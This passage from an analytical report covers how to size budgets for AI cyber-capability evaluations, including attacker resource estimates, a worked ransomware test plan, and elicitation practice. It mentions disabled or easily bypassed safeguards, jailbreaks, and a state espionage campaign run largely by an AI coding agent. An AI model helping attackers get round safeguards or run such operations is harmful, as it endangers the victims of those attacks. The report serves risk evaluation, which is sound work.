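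Other estimates are much higher. Ruiloba Portilla's were 27-fold and 73-fold, and Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the test and the score. Epoch AI now considers its earlier work less suitable for this purpose, partly because it didn't account for newer reasoning models using many more tokens. Five to ten times a year is the better figure to plan with, though none of the studies measured hacking. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the rate also varied with difficulty, from 1.7 times a year for the lowest science scores to 31 times for the highest.

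The decline may also slow. Epoch AI points out that very small models probably can't be good general agents however well developers train them, and that cheap models trained to imitate expensive ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

If costs do fall five- to tenfold in a year, the group's $1,000 will buy a year from now what $5,000 to $10,000 buys today. On AISI's curve, that adds 8 to 11 percentage points to the success rate. Over six months, costs would fall by a factor of two to three, so an evaluator who expects to test again then could raise the cap from $1,000 to $3,000 now. The group will still pay only $1,000, so the 7.4% threshold and the 40 runs don't change.

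Most of the price decline behind this correction comes from newer models, so the correction covers the successors of the model under test as well as the model itself. The threefold increase is about right for estimating what the group will be able to do by next summer. It is too cautious for deciding only whether to release this model, if each successor will have its own test. In that case, correcting for the fall in this model's own price is enough.

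The successor may be an open-weight model, which no company controls. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap for the next version, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months in October. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, stressed that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, which is consistent with a lag of half a year when progress is this fast. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models are also much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass. A developer's safeguards may therefore delay criminals' access to an ability by about six months.

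Evaluators don't fully benefit from falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models are bigger and reason for longer.

### The finished plan

| Part of the plan | What the group has | What the evaluator does | Evaluator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 20 person-months | 20 person-months, starting from the best scaffold available | $500,000 |
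| Fine-tuning | $10,000 | The same amount of computing | $10,000 |
| Practice runs | $10,000 | Three times as much, for falling prices | $30,000 |
| Attack runs | $1,000 for each of 40 targets | 40 runs of up to $3,000 | Up to $120,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | | Up to $660,000 |

The plan starts from the best scaffold available, which roughly substitutes for the tools that other groups might share. It doesn't account for defenders, which tends to overstate the risk. Apart from the change in prices, it also leaves out improvements in the months after release, which tends to understate the risk.

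Labour makes up three-quarters of the cost. A developer can afford this, especially if existing scaffolds cover part of the 20 person-months, but a small independent tester probably can't. The tester could instead do five person-months of work, measure how much the last two added, and estimate how much more the remaining 15 might add. This estimate would be an extrapolation, but readers could see the extrapolation. Time is also a problem, because fitting 20 person-months into the 20 business days in the EU Code takes about 20 engineers.

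Token budgets in dollars also need a date and a token count. If every token were new input at the November 2026 list price in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), $3,000 would buy 375 million tokens. At the per-token cost of AISI's most expensive long attempt, it would buy about 2.5 billion. Some of that gap comes from differences between models, and some from the discounts providers give for text a model has already processed.

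If every attack run failed, the evaluator could report that the model, with safeguards off, failed to deploy ransomware in 40 runs on 20 undefended practice networks. The report would state that each run cost up to $3,000 at November 2026 prices, after 20 person-months of engineering and $40,000 of fine-tuning and practice. It would also include the token counts, the success rates at $100, $300 and $1,000 for any steps the model completed, and the assumption that the group spends a tenth of its money on AI. When a model never solves a task, Irregular similarly asks how much the evaluator spent on running the model and how much on helping it through tools or human assistance.

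### A lone amateur and a state team

An amateur at RAND's lowest level has up to $1,000 and several days. If half the money goes on AI, the plan is one person working for a week with $500 of tokens per run and no fine-tuning. Forty runs cost at most $20,000, plus about $6,000 for the person's work. Matching the amateur's skill is harder. An experienced hacker writing the prompts would supply the skill the amateur lacks, so the evaluator should use someone with little experience and publicly available scaffolds. The amateur will face the released product's safeguards, so the evaluator should test that product as well as an open-weight model. There are also far more amateurs than ransomware groups, and if an amateur publishes a jailbreak, the evaluator should run the test again.

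A state team at OC4 has 100 people for a year and up to $10 million. A tenth of each is 120 person-months and $1 million, all for one target. The labour would cost the evaluator about $3 million, or $25,000 per person-month. GENIE's $350,000 per person a year is about $29,000 a month, which is close to the evaluator's rate, so for an agency like the NSA it hardly matters whether the evaluator matches months or dollars. For a contractor like i-Soon, the choice matters as much as it does for the ransomware group.

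Forty runs at $1 million would cost $40 million, which nobody will spend on one test. The evaluator could instead make some runs at $10,000 and extrapolate the capability curve to $1 million. That is 6.6 doublings, which would add about 23 percentage points at AISI's rate, but no one has shown that the rate holds anywhere near that far. A failure at $10,000 can't rule out success by a state, so the report should give both the measured and extrapolated figures. Starting the model inside the network with a working exploit would make the result more useful than spending another $100,000 on tokens would.

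### What developers and government testers disclose

Published limits are hard to compare with this plan, because testers express them in different units.

| Test | Limit on each run | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine (ExploitBench) | 300 turns | Ten runs per flaw, safeguards off |
| Anthropic: exploits for 869 known flaws (ExploitGym) | 2 hours or 6 hours | Safeguards off |
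| AISI: narrow cyber tasks | 2.5 million tokens | Simple scaffold, same cap for every model |
| AISI: practice networks | Up to 100 million tokens | Ten attempts, no defenders |
| Example plan for the ransomware group | $3,000 (very roughly 375 million to 2.5 billion tokens) | 40 runs, 20 person-months of engineering |

A limit of 300 turns doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of money. In Irregular's costlier challenge, runs of up to 1,000 steps averaged about $40, and at that rate 300 turns would cost about $12. The cost for Mythos 5.1 could easily be several times higher but would still be far below $3,000. A limit in hours is even harder to convert to dollars, since a faster model gets more done in the same time.

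The size of the budget hardly matters for some of Anthropic's results. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, so a larger budget couldn't have changed the conclusion. The budget is more relevant for the V8 flaws, where the model produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs. In half of those runs, the software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. This raised the average from 11.80 to 12.61 of the 16 steps towards a full exploit and took almost no engineering effort, so a criminal would surely do the same.

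A few developers have published costs. Irregular notes that the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the average cost of a trial and of a successful trial on one cyber benchmark, and that an update to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges. Both models date from 2025. Since developers can calculate these figures, it seems fair to expect them for every cyber test. Gundlach and colleagues ask the same of evaluators in general.

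In biology the scarce resource is experts' time. Anthropic had teams of specialists work with Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours on research problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The specialists resembled the staff of the well-funded weapons programme in Anthropic's scenario, but they had far less time than such a programme, which could keep its scientists at work for two years.

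Earlier practice relied less on budget size than on why models failed. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) divide failures into three kinds. Spurious failures, such as refusals, software bugs, or submitting an answer with most of the tokens unused, have easy fixes that work on almost any task. Real failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Tradeoff failures, such as checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out, have fixes that help on some tasks and hurt on others.

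Under these guidelines, the evaluator works on a set of practice tasks until no spurious failures remain and they have worked on the five most important causes of failure. The evaluator then runs the real test, and either fixes any new spurious failures or counts those runs as successes. Someone reads every run that fell short and writes down why. Finally, the evaluator declares that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR described these guidelines as informed guesswork that had not yet been tried in a full evaluation.

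The guidelines never mention what an attacker could afford, but they can guide the 20 person-months of engineering in the worked plan, which doesn't specify the engineers' tasks. The engineers should start with spurious failures, because a criminal would fix those in the first week. Sorting the failures also helps to predict what more money would buy. A higher token cap will help if most runs end because the tokens ran out, but probably not if most end in the same technical misunderstanding. METR's protocol of the same year was meant to let a small team complete a full evaluation in about a month for a few million dollars, so $660,000 for one type of attacker isn't extravagant.

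### The search for a minimum informative budget

*More compute, more capability* describes AISI's work on "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets at which a test result reflects something about the model and not just the budget cap. To find one, AISI raises the budget and checks whether the increase still lets the model solve harder tasks.

With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best current models can complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability. Raising the cap to 50 million tokens increases that length to about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes a human 12 hours, but 2.5 million tokens is almost certainly too few to show what these models can do. AISI keeps the low cap in its long-running series so that it can compare models over time. Without a cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate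 a task length.

An evaluator can stop at the minimum informative budget or the attacker's budget, whichever is lower. If the model's reach stops growing at $200, there is little point in testing up to the ransomware group's budget of $3,000. If it is still growing at $3,000, the test has covered what the group could do, but the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability and is weak evidence of what richer attackers could do.

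The point where growth stops is hard to find because a flat curve may still jump later. The plateau also depends on the scaffold, so an evaluator with a poor one may find it too early. Last year's minimum will probably be too low for this year's model. AISI is trying to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. If that works, it would help most with state attackers, whose budgets no evaluator can match.

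### Common mistakes

Readers can spot many of the usual errors from what a report includes and leaves out.

| Mistake | How it shows in a report |
|---|---|
| Using the group's yearly budget as the cap for one run | One large dollar figure, and no number of targets |
| Matching wages in dollars | Elicitation costs in dollars, but no person-months |
| Spending the development money on longer runs | A high token cap with a standard scaffold and no engineering work |
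| Stopping while the model is still improving | A single score, with many runs ending at the cap |
| Using a cap meant for comparing models to estimate what attackers can do | The same cap as in reports on much older models |
| Counting spurious failures as lack of ability | Refusals and crashes among the failures, or poor results on easy tasks |
| Tuning the scaffold to the practice tasks | Much better scores on practice tasks than on the real test |
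| Correcting only in the developer's favour | Discounts for safeguards and defenders, but none for time, prices or other groups |
| Letting a dollar figure go out of date | No token count and no date for the prices |

The tuning mistake can make a model's score too high or too low. A scaffold that fits the practice tasks too closely may do worse on the real ones than a plainer version, so METR suggests running a less specialised version as a check. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are well known. If that model scores far below its usual level, the test is probably at fault.

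## How far wrong the estimates can be

An estimate of an attacker's budget multiplies several uncertain numbers, such as a group's income, the share it spends, and the fraction of that spending that goes to AI. Suppose each of four factors could be three times too high or too low. If all four were too high by that much, or all too low, the product would be off by a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. Independent errors combine on a logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four equal errors are together twice as large as one. Doubling an error on that scale squares the factor, and three squared is nine.

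The same method, which treats the five factors as independent, narrows the earlier range for the non-wage budget of a large ransomware group's core from $44,000 to $36 million down to about $210,000 to $5.7 million. The new range is roughly five times either side of the $1.1 million middle estimate. Going from a group's total budget to the $1,000 of tokens per target in the worked plan takes two more guesses, the share spent on AI and the number of targets. If the share could be off fivefold and the number of targets twofold, the combined uncertainty, including the budget's, is about elevenfold, and the $1,000 could be anywhere from $90 to $11,000.

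Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the factors aren't fully independent. The core's share of each ransom, the portion it spends and the portion that isn't wages all rest largely on the Conti leak. If Conti was an unusual group, all three could be wrong together.

### What a ninefold error does to the result

On AISI's cyber tasks, success rose by 3.4 percentage points each time the budget doubled. At that rate, an evaluator who set the budget nine times too low (3.2 doublings) would measure success about 11 points too low. A developer who thought a model succeeded 40% of the time would probably choose the same safeguards as one who knew the true rate was 51%.

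For some models, an error in the budget estimate would matter even less. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget made almost no difference to one model on Cybench's hacking puzzles. The choice of benchmark affected success rates more than anything else in the analysis. An evaluator of that model should worry less about the attacker's budget and more about whether the tasks resemble real attacks. But Claude Opus 4.8's score on the same puzzles rose steeply with spending, so an evaluator has to measure how a model's score changes with spending before assuming that an error in the budget matters little.

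An 11-point error is also more serious when success is rare. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a danger threshold.

Profit-seeking attackers are a partial exception. In the worked plan, the ransomware group needed a 7.4% success rate to justify spending $1,000 on a target. If the group could afford $9,000 and spent it all, it would need a 67% success rate to break even on a median ransom. A model whose success rate rose from 2% to 13% with the extra money still wouldn't be worth using that way. Unlike a state, the group is limited by the size of the ransom before it is limited by its wealth. The evaluator should therefore take more care in estimating the value of a success and how quickly the success rate rises with spending than in estimating the group's wealth.

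Errors in the budget estimate matter more for tasks with a minimum cost. No model finished AISI's practice network "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens, which cost $36 at the per-token rate of AISI's most expensive long run. An evaluator who estimated the attacker's budget at $30 when it was really $45 would report that the model couldn't complete the network.

Too small a budget also makes progress look slower. AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the trend in the length of cyber task the best models could handle was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer who relied on the smaller budget would expect the next dangerous ability to arrive later than it actually would.

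An evaluator's lack of money can cause a similar delay. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated evaluators who dropped the hardest tasks because they couldn't afford them. The danger threshold was the ability to do work that takes a person about two weeks. Evaluators who used a weighted score of tasks solved were late to notice that models had crossed it, and the less money they had, the more likely they were to miss it entirely before the simulation ended in 2030. Evaluators who fitted a curve of success against task length had no such delay. However, the simulated models followed exactly that kind of curve, which gave the second method an advantage it might not have in practice.

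Even a measured curve may not show what an attacker with less money would achieve, if its lower points come from rescoring long runs. METR (2026) points out that someone who expects to work for a day chooses a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a week. A model that knew it had only $100 might therefore do better than the first $100 of a $3,000 run suggests. METR doesn't know how large this effect is.

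### Errors that don't cancel

Biases are more dangerous than random errors because they can all be in the same direction. If four factors are each 1.5 times too low, their product is about five times too low.

The traced ransom totals are almost certainly too low. In *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, Marrinan (2026) explains that tracing firms leave out much of what they suspect because they work to a standard that will hold up in court. He cites an academic study of Chainalysis's data on three criminal services. At most 0.15% of the addresses Chainalysis had labelled were wrong, but it had found only 25%, 79% and 95% of the services' known addresses. If its coverage of ransoms fell in that range, the $820 million it traced for 2025 would imply a true total of $860 million to $3.3 billion. The comparison is loose because addresses hold different amounts and the 25% was for a service designed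 to hide the flow of money. Still, it suggests that doubling the traced total, as the high estimate for the core group did, may be too small a correction.

Leaked accounts, by contrast, would lead an evaluator to overestimate most groups' budgets, because Conti, LockBit and Black Basta were all large, while hundreds of other groups are small. Murray and colleagues add that attackers usually reveal only their successes, which makes a typical attack look more profitable than it is. The discounts Hacking Team got suggest that sellers' asking prices also tend to be too high.

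Surveys of victims can greatly overstate losses. Suppose 2,000 companies answer a survey in a country with 6 million. Each answer stands for 3,000 companies, so one respondent who wrongly reports a $1 million loss adds $3 billion to the national total. Nobody can report a negative loss to offset the error. The researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley have criticised cybercrime surveys because a few answers can dominate the results.

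The figures that Murray and colleagues collected for their ransomware model show how badly surveys can disagree. In a 2023 survey, 73% of companies said ransomware had hit them in the past year. A later British government survey found that only 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack of any kind, phishing included. For companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million, the security company Sophos reported an average ransom payment of $330,000 and an average demand of $109,000. Victims don't normally pay three times what criminals demand, so the two averages must cover different victims, or a few huge payments must dominate the payment average.

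Definitions can cause larger errors than any of these. Murray and colleagues found a count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That would be about 160,000 attempts, or some 500 a day, for each of the roughly 3,000 people they thought might be carrying out attacks. The count presumably included every malicious email or automated scan. Murray and colleagues count an attempt only if the attacker at least tries an exploit on a vulnerable machine, and they estimate that a group of ten makes 200 such attempts a year.

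Old figures mostly make attackers look weaker than they are, because the same money buys more every month. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months, about half its estimate from the previous November. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the kind of exploit behind the most destructive worms (programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves). The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029. Both forecasts were made before Anthropic's Mythos models, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative.

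If a bias clearly pushes an estimate in one direction, the evaluator should correct for it by moving the middle estimate. Widening the range on both sides would leave the middle estimate biased.

### Which attackers the evidence covers best

The ranges in this table are rough judgements based on the evidence for each kind of attacker. The ones for states are especially rough.

| Attacker | Main evidence | How far off the budget could be, either way |
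|---|---|---|
| Core of a large ransomware group | Traced ransoms and leaked accounts | 5 times |
| Company that hacks for a state | Leaked contracts, nearly all from i-Soon | 5 times for one job |
| Ransomware affiliate | Ransom shares, with few records of spending | 5 to 10 times |
| Lone amateur | No accounts, but personal savings set a limit | 10 times |
| North Korean cryptocurrency thieves | Well-documented thefts, but no record of what returns to the hackers | 30 times |
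| Leading intelligence agency | National totals and one leaked budget from 2013 | 100 times |
| Terrorist or ideological group | One well-documented programme | No meaningful range |

Budget estimates are most reliable for large ransomware groups, because evaluators can compare payments on a public ledger with messages between the people who received the money. Even so, estimates of monthly spending by Conti, one such group, differ more than threefold. Estimates for state contractors are almost as reliable because a contract gives the price of a particular job, though i-Soon may not be a typical contractor.

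Estimates of amateurs' budgets rank fairly low in reliability, but the error is cheap to cover. If an amateur might have $5,000 for tokens instead of $500, the evaluator can run the test at $5,000. No evaluator can spend $100 million on a test in case an intelligence agency has that much instead of the estimated $1 million.

Knowing what attackers spend is also different from knowing what they can do. Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and superforecasters about the risk from worms, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. The respondents broadly agreed on the risk's order of magnitude but disagreed sharply about how capable mid-tier attackers were and how willing states would be to launch a worm attack. Better financial records would do little to settle either question. Some of the most damaging attackers didn't develop their own best tools. The exploits behind WannaCry and NotPetya,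 the two most destructive worms of 2017, came from the NSA, and attackers used them within two months of a public leak.

### Comparing the estimates with real attacks

AI companies can see some of what criminals do with their models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the actor's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm.

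Skill was a poor guide to risk, correlating only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the company's shorter account, reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Claude graded skill from the actors' prompts and use of tools, so the measure is rough. Still, the result is another reason to leave out the model's help when recording an attacker's skills.

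About 80% of the actors used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so they had a good commercial scaffold without having to build one. Evaluators sometimes assume that criminals will have worse scaffolds than a laboratory does. An evaluator who gives the model a deliberately simple scaffold for this reason is probably testing a weaker attacker than the typical one in this group.

Most actors used the model to prepare attacks. Only 6.5% used it to move through a network after a break-in, the skill many practice networks test. But their use was changing quickly. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of actors as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second, partly because more of them were using the model inside victims' networks, though better detection may also have contributed.

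The highest-scoring case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 and attributed to a state-sponsored group. The group used 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk actors. Its advantage was a scaffold that let Claude Code carry out much of the operation on its own, while people chose the goals and kept control of important decisions. The group built the scaffold from a commercial agent and open-source security tools. This is some evidence that a state can spend its AI development budget mostly on engineers' time, and little on tokens or secret exploits. Testers simulating such an attacker should therefore put more effort into the scaffold before they raise the token cap.

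These cases are much less informative about money. The risk score doesn't include spending, although a company that charges by the token must know how many tokens each account used. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published the distribution of tokens used by banned accounts, evaluators could check the assumption that a group spends a tenth of its budget on AI. The accounts wouldn't be a fair sample, because Guru and colleagues chose only those with enough detail to analyse, and careful attackers may escape detection or run open-weight models on their own computers.

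There is little evidence about time either, apart from a few well-documented cases such as the months-long Binance theft.

### Stating the attacker's resources as probabilities

SaferAI, the organisation that led the work by Murray and colleagues, uses ranges for attackers' resources instead of single figures. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the baseline model has these values:

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
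|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of about ten people making such attacks | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

Murray and colleagues start their estimate of ten groups with 700 ransomware affiliates and assume that about 200 of them are ten-person groups. They then assume that 40% of these attack firms of the right size, that 40% of those both lock and steal files, and that 29% of the groups still left get in through a software flaw. They get the low end of their range by setting all the uncertain shares low, and the high end by setting them all high. If those shares are independent, the range should be narrower, at roughly 2 to 20 groups. The wider range may still be better, because the 700 is also a guess and they don't vary it.

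The model also allows a second estimate of spending. Murray and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that some ransomware groups cost about $100,000 a month to run, though they doubt its usefulness because it doesn't give the size of the groups. At 200 attempts a year, that is $6,000 per attempt, with a range of $2,400 to $16,000 based on the range for attempts. The estimate from ransom payments was less than $2,000. A gap of three times or somewhat more is reasonable for two methods that share so little data.

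To combine the factors, the model draws a random value for each one from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. This produces a distribution of possible harm, which shows how likely the extremes are. The modellers can also check how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty. No single factor dominated in SaferAI's models, so better data on any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

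The ranges are only as reliable as the judgement behind them. Nine human experts estimated how AI would change the ransomware model. Experts who disagree with the others should be less certain, but while some gave wide ranges when they were far from the group's average, others hardly widened theirs. SaferAI used language models to simulate experts for the other eight scenarios. On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increases in total risk calculated from the two sets of estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

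Ranges are still useful for choosing a test budget. If testing too low is 19 times as bad as testing too high by the same number of doublings, the evaluator should choose a budget that has a 95% chance (19 ÷ 20) of covering the attacker's budget. If the middle estimate is $1,000 and the ninefold range covers the middle 90% of possibilities, the test budget should be $9,000. If the two mistakes were equally bad, it would be $1,000. The ratio is a value judgement, but stating it lets a regulator see how much of the test budget comes from evidence about attackers and how much is safety margin.

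### Testing without an estimate

Developers can instead skip the estimate and assume an attacker at least as strong as any real one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this attacker a bounding adversary. For example, a developer might hire 100 full-time contractors to try to misuse the model. They would probably outnumber the lone terrorists trying to do the same, and each would probably be more skilled, so if the contractors failed, the terrorists would probably fail too.

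The developer still needs some knowledge of the attacker to compare the two sides' labour and skills. But it only has to show that the test team is stronger, which is much easier than working out whether a terrorist has $3,000 or $30,000. The argument works well for amateurs and small groups, but not for a leading state agency.

Another approach is to keep raising the budget until the results stop improving, but they may not stop, as McFadyen and colleagues found on cyber tasks. METR notes that a score "at the plateau" is undefined if the curve never flattens. The evaluator then has to choose a slope that counts as flat enough and justify that choice.

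METR describes a measure that could justify a limit on test spending without an estimate of the attacker's wealth. A buyer who can pay for either a model or people should spend on the model until the next dollar would achieve more if spent on a person. A criminal group with cheap programmers would reach that point sooner than an American company. The evaluator would need to know the group's wages and how human performance on the task rises with spending, and measuring that rise could cost more than the original test.

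Overestimating attackers' budgets makes tests more expensive and can also hurt defenders. A developer might restrict a model because of an attack that no real criminal would pay for, and defenders would lose access too. Kassianik and colleagues also tested models on a public set of security investigations. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 94% of the available points for a total of $28.80. The answers may have been in its training data, so its true ability is probably lower, but the result suggests how much inexpensive help defenders could lose. Safeguards affected 5 of Claude Fable 5's 93 attempts at the same defensive work. Kassianik and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure what models can do within a cost limit, because peak ability alone is a poor guide to practical use.

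Supporters of worst-case testing can reply that a developer can respond to an alarm, even a false one, by giving vetted defenders access first instead of withholding the model from everyone. When Halstead and Righetti asked about a four-month head start for defenders before an open release, the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought it would reduce the risk from worms. They disagreed about how much, and several respondents doubted that four months was enough. A delay like that does fairly little harm if the developer has overestimated an attacker, whereas underestimating one could lead to irreversible damage.

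Estimating the budget is usually the better approach when the model is closed and the attackers are ordinary criminals. The evidence is good enough to set a range, the value of a ransom limits what attackers would spend, and the developer can test again if criminals turn out to be richer or better equipped. Redwood Research points out that a developer can also retest as elicitation methods improve, as long as it keeps the model secure on its own servers.

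Worst-case testing makes more sense for open-weight models, and OpenAI used it for its open-weight model in 2025. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw them or add safeguards, and anyone can improve the model for years. Redwood doubts that a developer could approximate the work of the whole machine-learning research community. Even a very expensive test before release would therefore need an extra margin for others' later improvements.
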